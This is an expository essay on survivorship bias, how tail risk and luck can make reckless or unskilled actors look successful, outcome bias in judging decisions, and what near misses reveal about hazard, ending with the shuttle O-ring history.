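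Carpenter and Lynch (1998), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, found such false reversals in simulations of American mutual funds whenever survival depended on performance over several periods. When survival depended on a single period, the false persistence was always smaller than the persistence recent studies had reported. Carhart and colleagues later confirmed with real funds that leaving out those that had closed weakens the evidence of persistence. Survivorship bias therefore doesn't always favor the hypothesis under test, and anyone correcting for it has to know roughly how the failures dropped out.

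### The bias that remains when the dead funds are back

A sample that includes dead funds can still give a biased estimate of average alpha. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, points out that a fund can earn low returns because its manager is bad or unlucky. Funds close after low returns, so many close just after a run of bad luck, before later years can dilute it, while lucky funds stay open long enough for their luck to even out. If a researcher estimates each fund's alpha from its own record and averages the results, the average is therefore too low.

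By the simplest of Linnainmaa's three measures, the average recorded alpha was −0.71% a year, while the true average estimated from his model is 0.05%. The gap is 0.76 percentage points, and the other two measures give gaps of 0.83 and 0.85. These are about as large as the ordinary survivorship bias in many mutual fund studies, but in the opposite direction. Most managers still fail to beat the market after costs, but in the published version (2013), Linnainmaa estimates that about 12% of funds have alphas above 2% a year.

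Linnainmaa compares this with parents who keep having children until they have a boy. Half of all the children are still girls. But half of the families have just one child, a boy, and the average share of girls per family is only 31%.

The same mistake is easy to make with disasters. Among the 2,000 imaginary actors, dividing the reckless half's disasters by its total years gave the correct hazard rate of 10%. Suppose someone instead calculates a rate for each reckless actor and averages the thousand rates. An actor that failed in its first year has a rate of 100%, one that failed in its second year has 50%, and the survivors have zero. The average is about 24%, more than twice the true rate, even though it includes every failure. It is too high because the very short records of actors that failed early count as much as the long ones.

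### Ten actors and one unknown hazard

A fund's returns provide much more information than the fact that it survived, but five years without a disaster can show only that an actor survived those years. What an observer should conclude from that record still depends on commonality and on how she found the actor.

Imagine ten mining companies that all adopt the same new way of bracing their tunnels. Nobody knows whether the hazard rate is 1% or 20% a year, but it is the same for all ten, and the observer thinks the two rates are equally likely. A disaster closes a company for good. A company has a 95% chance of surviving five years if the rate is 1%, and a 33% chance if it is 20%.

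If she names one company in advance and it survives, the likelihood ratio is 95/33, or about 2.9, in favor of the low hazard. Her probability for the low hazard rises from 50% to 74%.

Now suppose a salesman for the method takes her to a company that has survived five years. He would have taken her to any survivor, and she doesn't know what happened to the other nine. She has learned only that at least one of the ten survived. This was almost certain at a hazard of 1%, and at 20% its probability was still 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or 98%. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so her probability stays at about 50%. Even if she visits the same mine she would have named in advance, its five clean years are almost no evidence when it is chosen this way.

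The number of companies that started makes all the difference here:

| Companies that started | Chance that the hazard is 1%, after the salesman shows a survivor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 50% |

If there is only one company, the salesman can't choose which one to show, so his visit is as good evidence as the survival of a company you named in advance. But somebody always survives when there are enough companies, just as some sailors survived to have their pictures hung in Samothrace.

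If the observer finds out what happened to all ten, she no longer has to worry about the salesman. Suppose three survived. This is nearly four million times as likely at a hazard of 20% as at 1%, so the hazard is almost certainly 20%. Eight survivors would have made the 1% hazard 96% likely, seven would have made it 40% likely, and six less than 2%. It also no longer matters whether she named one of the survivors in advance, because the full count already includes all the information from that one's survival.

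All this assumes that the companies share one hazard. Suppose instead that each has its own method, and each method separately has an even chance of being the 1% kind or the 20% kind. The salesman again shows her a survivor, choosing among them without regard to their methods. Her probability that this company has the low hazard should now be 74%, just as if she had named it in advance. The other companies may all have collapsed, but their methods were different, so their fate is no evidence about this one. (Choosing the most successful survivor instead of any survivor is another matter, since success can itself be a sign of risk.)

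*Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes Yekutieli's general version of this contrast. An observer can ignore the selection if each attempt comes with a new draw of the unknown quantity, but has to correct for it if a single draw stays fixed while attempts repeat until one succeeds. The dispute over what humanity's survival shows is partly about whether a similar correction applies.

Real actors usually share some of their danger but not all of it. For example, companies may buy the same equipment but train their crews differently. If the observer thinks the ten companies are equally likely to share one hazard or to have separate ones, the survivor she visits has about a 62% chance of having the low hazard.

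## Why the most successful records can belong to the most reckless

Business writers, investors and people looking for someone to copy usually study the most successful survivors rather than survivors in general. This can skew their evidence toward reckless people, because a risk that ruins many of those who take it often brings the rest large gains.

### Adding money to the two thousand actors

So far the 2,000 imaginary actors have only survived or met with disaster. Suppose they also earn returns, and that a disaster takes everything an actor has. A cautious actor who gets through the year grows by 5%, and a reckless one grows by 15.5%. The expected result is the same for both:

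0.99 × 1.05 = 0.90 × 1.155 = 1.0395

Both strategies therefore earn the same return on average, about 4% a year. But after ten years each cautious survivor has 1.63 times its starting money, and each reckless survivor has 4.22 times. In a ranking by wealth, the 349 reckless survivors all place above the 904 cautious ones.

A randomly chosen survivor is still probably cautious, but every survivor in the richest quarter is reckless. Each further clean year makes the reckless survivors another 10% richer compared with the cautious ones.

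Real returns vary for many other reasons, which makes the ranking less clear-cut but doesn't reverse it. If luck also gives each survivor's yearly growth a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 118 of the 125 richest are still reckless.

The reckless strategy can even lose money on average. If the reckless survivors' money grew by only 10% a year, an investment spread evenly over all 1,000 reckless actors would lose about 10% of its value in ten years, while the same investment spread over the cautious actors would grow by 47%. Yet without the extra luck, the 349 richest actors would still all be reckless.

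### Practices that only add risk

Jerker Denrell, a behavioral scientist, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that managers who learn by watching other companies see too few failures, which Denrell calls the undersampling of failure. A practice that makes results more variable but no better on average can therefore look beneficial.

Suppose 100 firms follow a safe practice and 100 follow a risky one. Mean profit in both groups equals the industry average, but the standard deviation is 10 points in the safe group and 20 in the risky group. Any firm more than 10 points below average closes. If profits follow a normal distribution, about 84 safe firms and 69 risky ones remain. The safe survivors' mean profit is 2.9 points above the industry average and the risky survivors' is 10.2 points above, so anyone who studies only the survivors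 will conclude that the risky practice adds more than 7 points of profit, when it actually has no effect on mean profit.

Finding the closed firms would correct these averages, but it wouldn't help someone who studies only the top performers. Even with no firms missing, about 16 risky firms and 2 safe ones are more than 20 points above average.

Denrell argues that several popular ideas about management could arise from looking only at survivors. Among survivors, companies that concentrate their resources will seem to do better than those that spread them out. Companies that act on little information will also seem to do better than well-informed ones, probably because guessing sometimes leads to very good results as well as very bad ones.

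Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said that these founders were persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that a founder would also need those traits to fail spectacularly, because losing a fortune on a bad idea requires raising the money first. He makes a similar point about the advice to focus on a single product, since Kodak and Xerox did that too.

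The size and direction of the error depend on how the practice affects results. If it raises the average as well as the risk, judging only by survivors exaggerates a real benefit. If it makes results more even, as careful testing might, judging only by survivors makes it look less useful than it is.

Competition strengthens the effect, as James March showed in a 1991 model. Suppose steady firms average a score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wild firms average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. In a contest between one of each, the steady firm wins 62% of the time. With 100 of each, the best steady firm typically scores about 3.5 and the best wild firm about 7.5. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) points out that this also gives weak firms a reason to gamble, because they have little chance of coming first any other way.

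### When the second best are the ablest

The reckless winners above are no less able than anyone else. But in the model Denrell and Chengwei Liu present in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012), the very best performers are on average less able than those just below them.

In the model described in *A normative theory of luck*, performance depends on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success, and people differ less in ability than in the strength of this feedback. Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* uses Microsoft as an example. An introduction to IBM's chairman gave the company an early foothold, and customers then kept choosing its products because they needed software compatible with everyone else's.

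In a simpler version, half of all players are able and win 60% of the time, while the other half win 40% of the time. Each plays ten rounds. In half of the markets, the rounds are independent. In the other half, every later round has the same result as the first. An observer can see how many rounds a player won, but not which kind of market the player was in.

| Rounds won out of ten | Chance that the player is able |
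|---|---|
| 6 | 69% |
| 7 | 84% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 10 | 60% |

A player can finish with nine wins and one loss only where the rounds are separate, so a player with that record has passed close to ten tests. Even able players win ten separate rounds only 0.6% of the time, so almost everyone with a perfect score comes from a market with feedback, where one lucky round is enough. For the same reason, a player who lost all ten rounds is more likely to be able than one who lost nine.

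The drop disappears if the observer knows which market it is. A player with ten wins in separate rounds is 98% likely to be capable, while one with ten wins with feedback is 60% likely to be. *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (Denrell, Fang and Zhao, 2013) recommends this approach of accounting for differences in cumulative advantage before inferring anything about a firm's capabilities.

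The drop also almost disappears if ability matters enough. If able players won 99% of the time and the others 1%, a player with ten wins would be more than 99% likely to be an able one.

Denrell and Liu's result is stronger than the familiar observation that the best performer is rarely the most able. The essay *Why the tails come apart* explains that people who are extreme on a good predictor are seldom as extreme on the outcome. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest people are seldom the best players. This happens with any imperfect predictor, and better performers can still be more able on average.

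Some data fit the stronger claim. *A normative theory of luck* reports an analysis by Liu of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at around 40 to 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next result. A study of earnings found that the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. Neither finding tests the model directly, because a second hit also depends on luck, and ability at work includes more than cognitive ability.

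The misleading range is sometimes below the very top. In *The Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu find that feedback can produce a dip in quality partway up the scale, where informed observers should expect products with a larger market share to be worse on average. In a survey of academics described in *A normative theory of luck*, votes for impact could fall as citations rose among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management. The suggested explanation is that mediocre papers with a lucky start can reach this level, while some better papers with an unlucky start remain just below it.

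### How more selection can lower skill

*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that extra years of survival can become a sign of less skill, even though the oldest survivors have passed the most tests. This differs from the journalist's calculation, in which each clean year raised the odds that her fund was safe.

In one simulation of 50 firms, half of the firms that enter have a skill of 1 and the other half have a skill of 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, and its luck stays the same for its whole life. In each period the worst 10% of firms close and new ones replace them.

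If luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms among the survivors keeps rising. If extreme luck is much more common than that, the share rises at first, then falls back to near the original 50%. Firms that have survived 100 periods are then less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

The reason is that the performance a firm needs to survive keeps rising as weak firms close. Call that level c. Skilled firms need luck above c − 1, and the others need luck above c. Since the two types were equally common at the start, the skilled share of a group of firms above c is

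P(luck > c − 1) / [P(luck > c − 1) + P(luck > c)]

This formula gives very different results for the two distributions in their simulations:

| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share with normal luck | Skilled share with long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 51% |

If luck is normally distributed, a value above 5 is about a hundred times rarer than a value above 4, so one point of skill makes a huge difference. If luck is long-tailed, a firm lucky enough to exceed 19 will probably exceed 20 as well, so one point of skill hardly matters. A distribution is long-tailed if, for any fixed y, the ratio P(luck > c + y)/P(luck > c) approaches 1 as c grows. Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share returns to 50% if and only if the distribution of luck is long-tailed.

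That explains why the skilled share approaches 50%. Skilled firms start to fail more often than unskilled ones for a different reason. Early selection removes most of the unskilled firms with ordinary luck, so the unskilled survivors are extremely lucky and far above the level needed to survive. Skill protects many firms with only moderate luck for a while, but they fall below that level when it rises further.

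The paradox needs several conditions, one of which is that luck has to last. If firms get new luck every period, the skilled share always rises, even when luck is long-tailed, because each period is a new test. The imaginary actors face a new chance of disaster every year, so their clean years don't lose value as evidence in this way. Luck that only partly lasts can still be enough. In one set of simulations, the skilled share fell when 90% of a firm's performance carried over to the next period, but leveled off when only 80% did.

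Survival also has to depend on beating others. If every firm above a fixed level survives, the skilled share never falls. Skill must also have a limited effect compared with luck. A trader with no skill can have a spectacular year, but someone who usually runs 100 meters in 15 seconds will never run it in under 10 by luck. In the simulations, average skill kept rising when skill and luck were both long-tailed.

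Denrell and colleagues suggest that the conditions may hold in industries where products become more useful as more people buy them, and in academic careers, where early success attracts attention and citations add up. They offer these as illustrations and have not measured falling skill in either.

Average performance rises throughout the simulations, so an investor who only wants a share of a high-performing firm may do well to choose one of the oldest survivors. An imitator, who can copy a firm's methods but not its luck, would do better to study firms that have survived for a moderate time. Copying can produce the same paradox even when no firm closes. In another version of the model, each agent compares itself with a random other agent and switches strategies if the other is doing better. When luck is long-tailed, the better strategy first spreads and then declines, because the agents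 who stick with the worse one are very lucky.

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) reports a related drawback of copying in about 2,300 simulations of scientific communities. When scientists were more inclined to adopt theories that appeared successful, the theories looked better on average but performed very slightly worse. The worst theories improved, but the best ones declined considerably.

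### A fund that sells insurance

In all these examples, the observer sees each actor's performance correctly. But a short record usually contains no sign of tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, even when that is the main danger.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical man named Oz who opens a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if a certain event, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens within a year. The event has a 10% chance, so each contract sells for its fair price of $100,000. Oz puts the investors' money and the $11 million from the buyers into government bonds that pay 4%, which gives him enough to pay every buyer if the event happens.

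Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, so Oz owes nothing and the fund grows by 15.5% to about $115.5 million. If the event does happen, he pays out $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz sells the contracts at a fair price, which takes no skill, so his investors can expect to earn only about what the bonds pay.

The chance of five clean years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Oz charges the usual hedge fund fees of 2% of the money each year plus 20% of the returns above 4%. His expected income over the five years is more than $19 million, after allowing for the chance of a crash. If the fund closes after five clean years, nobody finds out what he was doing.

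Suppose one manager in ten can really earn 15.5% every year and the other nine are like Oz, with a 59% chance of five clean years. A skilled manager is then only 1.7 times as likely as one like Oz to have five clean years. Such a record raises the chance that a particular manager is skilled from 10% to only 16%, even though the returns look magnificent.

Real funds can do something similar with ordinary financial products. Foster and Young describe an example by Andrew Lo, in which a manager sells protection against falls in the American stock market of more than about 7% over the next one to three months. The manager collects money in most periods and loses a lot in a sharp fall. Agarwal and Naik found that many funds investing in stocks have returns that resemble those of this strategy. Foster and Young add that the resemblance doesn't prove the managers intend to deceive anyone. A manager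 who sincerely believes in his own skill can expose his investors to the same losses as a fraudulent one.

### The Foster and Young theorem

Oz's trick works for any pattern of returns that beats the market. Let x be a fund's result for a year divided by the result of a benchmark that anyone can buy, such as a stock index. An x of 1.03 means that the fund ended the year 3% ahead. Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill can reproduce any series x₁, x₂, …, x_T, with every x at least 1, with probability

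1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

A manager with w dollars can try to finish the year with x times what the benchmark would have given him. He picks an event with probability 1 − 1/x and sells contracts that will pay a total of xw dollars if it happens. Their fair price is xw × (1 − 1/x) = xw − w. He adds his own w and puts all xw dollars into the benchmark. If the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1/x, he reaches his target. Otherwise he loses everything. He does the same each year with that year's x, so his chance of succeeding every year is the product of the yearly chances.

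Foster and Young calculate how often such a manager would avoid exposure:

| Yearly return above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports don't make the manager more likely to be exposed. To gain 3% a year, he needs only a tiny gain each day, and he can fake each one with a probability very close to 1. Over ten years, his chance of avoiding exposure is still 74%, whether he reports 3,650 daily returns or ten annual ones.

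The probability in the theorem also limits how often a faker can succeed. Fair bets have no average gain, so a manager without skill has at most a 1/K chance of ending with K times the benchmark. If someone names a fund in advance and it ends with 20 times the benchmark, the chance of that without skill was at most 5%. But reaching that level takes about 101 years at 3% a year above the benchmark, and 17 years at 20%. The test also doesn't work if the fund is picked afterwards, because if 10,000 unskilled managers tried this, about 500 could succeed.

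### Why the returns are not enough

Foster and Young examine several proposals to address this by changing how managers are paid. One would make the manager wait ten years for a fee of 20% of the total gain above the benchmark. If the benchmark doubles in that time, a manager who fakes an extra 3% a year still has a 74% chance of collecting 13.8% of the fund's original size.

Another safeguard is to make the manager keep some of his own money in the fund. He can often cancel out the risk to his own share with trades elsewhere. Even if the rules prevent that, he still expects to profit, because his bets break even on average and he collects fees from the other investors.

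Penalties for bad results look more promising. Suppose a manager must set aside δ dollars, which he loses if the fund collapses. Let X be the product of all the x's and φ the fee for achieving them. A skilled manager could have earned δ(X − 1) by investing the δ dollars herself, so she will accept the contract only if

φ > δ(X − 1)

A faker collects the fee φ with probability 1/X and loses his deposit δ with probability 1 − 1/X. If he cares only about his average gain, he will accept when φ/X > δ(1 − 1/X). Multiplying both sides by X gives the skilled manager's condition, so any penalty large enough to keep the faker out also keeps the skilled manager out. Penalties might still discourage a faker who dislikes risk.

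Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using only their past returns. Delaying bonuses or taking them back won't stop managers from gaming the scheme unless investors can also see their positions and strategies. In another abstract of the paper, Foster and Young add that some performance measures can resist manipulation, so their conclusion applies to pay schemes rather than to every use of a track record.

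Looking at the strategy can reveal losses that haven't happened yet. Anyone who saw Oz's 111 contracts could work out on the first day that the fund would lose nearly everything if the event occurred. Someone with only the returns would have to wait for the event, which takes ten years on average.

Disclosure is only a partial solution. Foster and Young warn that even a detailed audit might miss more complicated versions of the trick, and that it is extremely hard to design risk measures that managers can't get around. Skilled managers may also be reluctant to reveal how they make money, but they have a reason to find some way of proving their skill. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) compares the industry to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, and the bad may drive out the good.

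### When success does reflect skill

In many fields the top performers really are the most skilled, and luck mainly decides which of them finishes first. Survivorship bias therefore doesn't imply that successful people are usually frauds or gamblers.

*Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) describes simulated tournaments in which players of differing talent get a new amount of luck, between 0 and 1, in each round. Most of the final winners were very lucky in more than half of their rounds. But they were also highly talented, because the last few places went mainly to the most talented players. These tournaments lack two conditions for the paradox of selection, since luck has an upper limit and doesn't carry over from one round to the next.

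There is also a reasonable case for paying attention to the best funds. *Bayesian Performance Evaluation*, an early version of the mutual fund study by Baks and colleagues, finds that an investor would put nothing in any actively managed fund only if she believed that fewer than 1 in 100,000 managers could be expected to beat the benchmark by more than 0.25 percentage points a month, or about 3% a year. Very few people are that skeptical. But the calculation relies on measured returns, and a fund like Oz's would look excellent until the year it collapsed.

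Among ordinary companies, demonstrably superior performance seems to be real but quite rare. Polson and Scott (2012) reached this conclusion in *Good, great, or lucky?* after examining the return on assets of 53,038 companies in 93 countries over 45 years. They corrected for the companies' circumstances, the huge number of comparisons, and the tendency of one year's results to resemble the last. A company can be good without having a long enough record to prove it. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, tried to establish how long the record must be, using American companies from 1965 to 2008.

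Skill is hardest to identify where a few results are enormous. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd report that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total value. One lucky investment can therefore put an investor far ahead of the others. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found persistent differences between investors, which may indicate skill. But when returns are this uneven, a market with some skilled investors can still produce results that look random.

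The best evidence for skill is usually a result that luck or hidden risk is unlikely to produce. A musician may owe one huge hit to feedback, but several hits with different audiences are harder to explain that way. A business practice is best judged by the results of every company that tried it, including those that closed. A fund's returns in a crash can be more informative than its returns over many calm years. Oz's fund can't survive the event it sells insurance against, so a fund that did well in a year when that event happened wasn't using his strategy that year, even if its record is short.

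## Near misses and judging decisions by their outcomes

The contracts Oz sold were equally risky whether or not he had to pay. In experiments, however, people rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, even if they know the odds the decision-maker faced. This tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made is called outcome bias. It also leads people to see a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not, as a success.

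### The same operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

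Four more experiments gave similar results:

| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5 points higher |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points higher for the decision, 3.4 for competence |
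| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student gamble on their behalf | 18 of 56 became more willing after wins, 5 of 55 after losses |

The gambles are the clearest case because a roulette wheel decided them, so nobody could have had inside information. One man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

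In the fifth experiment, some students preferred the worse decision-maker. Their partner first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, with red winning each time. Switching was sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, which suggested that the unknown deck had plenty of reds. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to trust a partner who had won both times, and 12 of 29 became less willing to trust one who had lost both times.

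*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass experiment with 692 people online. Each person read only one ending, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory, as many of the original students had. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Neither study had a group that read the story without an ending, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

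People seem to judge decisions by their outcomes even when they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions that turned out well higher than ones that turned out badly. Most people in the replication thought outcomes should count, but even the 44 who disagreed gave successful decisions an average rating of 1.71 and failed ones 0.96.

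### When an outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey do not claim that outcomes are always irrelevant. A decision-maker may have known something the judge doesn't. A patient's death, for example, may indicate that the surgeon ignored a warning sign. An outcome can also be evidence about unknown odds, as with the first card from the mystery deck or a fund's clean record.

Outcome bias is different from hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Baron and Hershey told their students the odds to rule it out. In ordinary life the odds are rarely known, so both biases can distort the same judgment.

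One explanation for outcome bias is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In the second experiment, the students' ratings of these arguments supported this explanation for physicians' decisions, but not for patients' decisions or decisions about tests. A few people in the fourth experiment seemed to think of luck as a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician was lucky with decisions.

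The bias probably affects professionals too. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to mean much. They also cite evidence that people show less outcome bias if they first have to think about what the decision-maker intended.

### Five successful founders

Writers of success stories leave out the failures and choose which trait to write about, and almost any trait will have a few successful examples. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers allow for this when they know how the writer chose the examples.

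Researchers asked 1,317 people online to bet on whether an unnamed college graduate or an unnamed dropout had founded a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion. Participants would earn a $1 bonus if they chose a founder who had succeeded. Some first saw five successful founders who had graduated, others saw five who had dropped out, and the rest saw no examples. Both sets of examples came from Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp, which each had a founder who graduated and another who dropped out.

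| Founders shown | Participants | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| None | 460 | 47% | 74% |
| Five dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% |

The participants who saw founders also read that there were many examples of the opposite kind. They then had to confirm that the researchers had picked these founders because they had graduated or because they had dropped out, depending on which founders they saw. Lifchits and colleagues excluded everyone who got this wrong, so the 55-point gap comes entirely from people who had acknowledged the bias. The warning may have helped a little, but the experiment can't show how much because every group that saw examples also saw a warning.

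Many participants also made up a reason for their bet. Some wrote that graduates succeed because finishing college takes persistence, and others wrote that dropouts succeed because they are creative.

Like the surviving mine that the salesman chose to show, five founders picked in this way are almost no evidence. A fair sample of successful founders would be informative if the reader also knew how common the trait was among all founders. For example, if 10% of all founders had dropped out but 20% of successful ones had, dropouts would succeed 2.25 times as often as graduates:

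(20/10) / (80/90) = 2.25

Copying successful people or taking their advice doesn't necessarily help. *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* reports an experiment with 96 people in which participants imitated a successful person's choices, took more risk as a result and did worse. In the studies in *Tips From the Top*, 8,693 people played a game after getting advice from earlier players. The best players' advice was no more useful than anyone else's, but people believed it was. Outcome bias can't explain this belief, because nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best players gave more advice, and people apparently took the larger amount as a sign that the advice was better.

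### Near misses that look like successes

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same rating as the successful one, even though luck had obviously played a part in the near miss. Ratings for the manager who failed were significantly different.

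In a second set of studies, participants made risky decisions themselves. Students ran a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley explained the payoffs and gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

Taking more risk after near misses could have been sensible, since the equipment survived each one. But the participants did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. They seem to have taken more risk because they felt safer.

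Similar behavior occurs outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 in which people let their flood insurance lapse after escaping flood damage by luck.

People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks, according to an abstract by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Stressing how close the disaster came can remove this effect, but people then take only about as many precautions as if they had never heard of the near miss. An organization that wants them to be more careful than that probably has to do more than describe what happened.

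### What a near miss is evidence for

A near miss shows that danger arises, which is bad news, and that the last defense held, which is good news. To weigh these, it helps to split the hazard rate, h, into two parts. Let r be the number of dangerous events per year and c the chance that each one becomes a disaster. When h is small,

h ≈ r × c

For Wald's bombers, the dangerous events were hits. Near misses and disasters both count toward r, and the share of dangerous events that become disasters is the evidence about c.

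Suppose an inspector visits a chemical plant that has at most one dangerous event a year. She thinks it is equally likely that such events happen in 5% of years or in 50%. She also thinks it is equally likely that each event has a 10% or a 50% chance of becoming a disaster. The table shows her estimate of the plant's annual hazard, along with what it would be if she already knew one of the two parts:

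| What the inspector already knows | Before the year | After a quiet year | After a year with a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 8.3% | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| Events happen in 50% of years | 15% | 15% | 12.1% |
| An event has a 50% chance of becoming a disaster | 13.8% | 10.3% | 23% |

A near miss should reassure her if she already knows how often events happen, because she learns only that the defenses held once more. It should alarm her if she already knows how weak the defenses are. If she knows neither, it should do both, but with these numbers it should alarm her more than it reassures her.

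Over a long record, the two effects can cancel out. Suppose two plants have each gone 20 years without a disaster, one with 10 near misses and the other with 40. By the same method as the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on c, the chance that such an event becomes a disaster, is 26% for the first plant and 7% for the second. Multiplying these bounds by the plants' rates of 0.5 and 2 events a year gives annual hazards of up to about 13% and 14%. An inspector with no other evidence about c can't say that the plant with 40 near misses is more dangerous. But if records from similar plants show that 1 in 50 such events becomes a disaster, she should estimate annual hazards of 1% and 4%, and treat the extra near misses as a serious warning. The same question about c arises for nuclear close calls and incidents at AI developers.

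### Measuring the two parts

Researchers can count both parts directly where accidents are common enough. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded people's everyday driving, and the American road safety agency NHTSA used its data to identify 122 events in which a car ran off the road or nearly did. Of these, 28 were crashes and 94 were near-crashes, so c is about 23% if minor crashes count as disasters.

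This figure depends on what counts as a near-crash. A looser definition that doubled near-crashes to 188 would lower c to 13% and raise r without making drivers any safer. Crashes and near-crashes may also have different causes. For example, a driver who swerves back in time is awake, while one who runs off the road may be asleep.

Changes in how often people report near misses can change the figures in the same way. The New York Times, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, reported that near misses in NASA's database of confidential aviation safety reports had more than doubled in a decade, but it was unclear whether flying had become less safe or people were reporting more. If pilots start reporting twice the share of their near misses, r appears to double and c appears to halve, while the real hazard stays the same.

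Rosa and Narayan explain in *Moments that matter* that Britain's blood transfusion monitoring scheme counts an error as a near miss if someone catches it and it could otherwise have led to a transfusion of the wrong blood. The figures leave out errors that nobody notices and that happen to do no harm. The near-miss count therefore shows how often the checks succeed, but not how often they fail.

Where disasters are very rare, counting them can't give a useful estimate of c. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how high-hazard industries record near accidents instead. The American nuclear regulator has run such a program for decades. For each event, its analysts estimate the chance that the reactor's core would have been damaged, given which safeguards had failed and which were still available. This provides an estimate of c without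 requiring a meltdown, but its accuracy depends on the analysts' model of the plant.

The details of a near miss can matter more than the fact of survival. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, so a dangerous event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all of them. If two fail in the same event and the third works, the plant has survived a 10% chance of disaster. The double failure is also a reason to doubt that the safeguards are independent, since two independent safeguards would fail together in fewer than 3% of events.

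### The O-rings

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. Engineers first found erosion on an O-ring after the second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any erosion, but it recurred on later flights, and those shuttles returned safely. In April 1985, hot gas got past a main O-ring and eroded its backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight that followed. On January 28, 1986, a booster joint failed on Challenger, and all seven people on board died.

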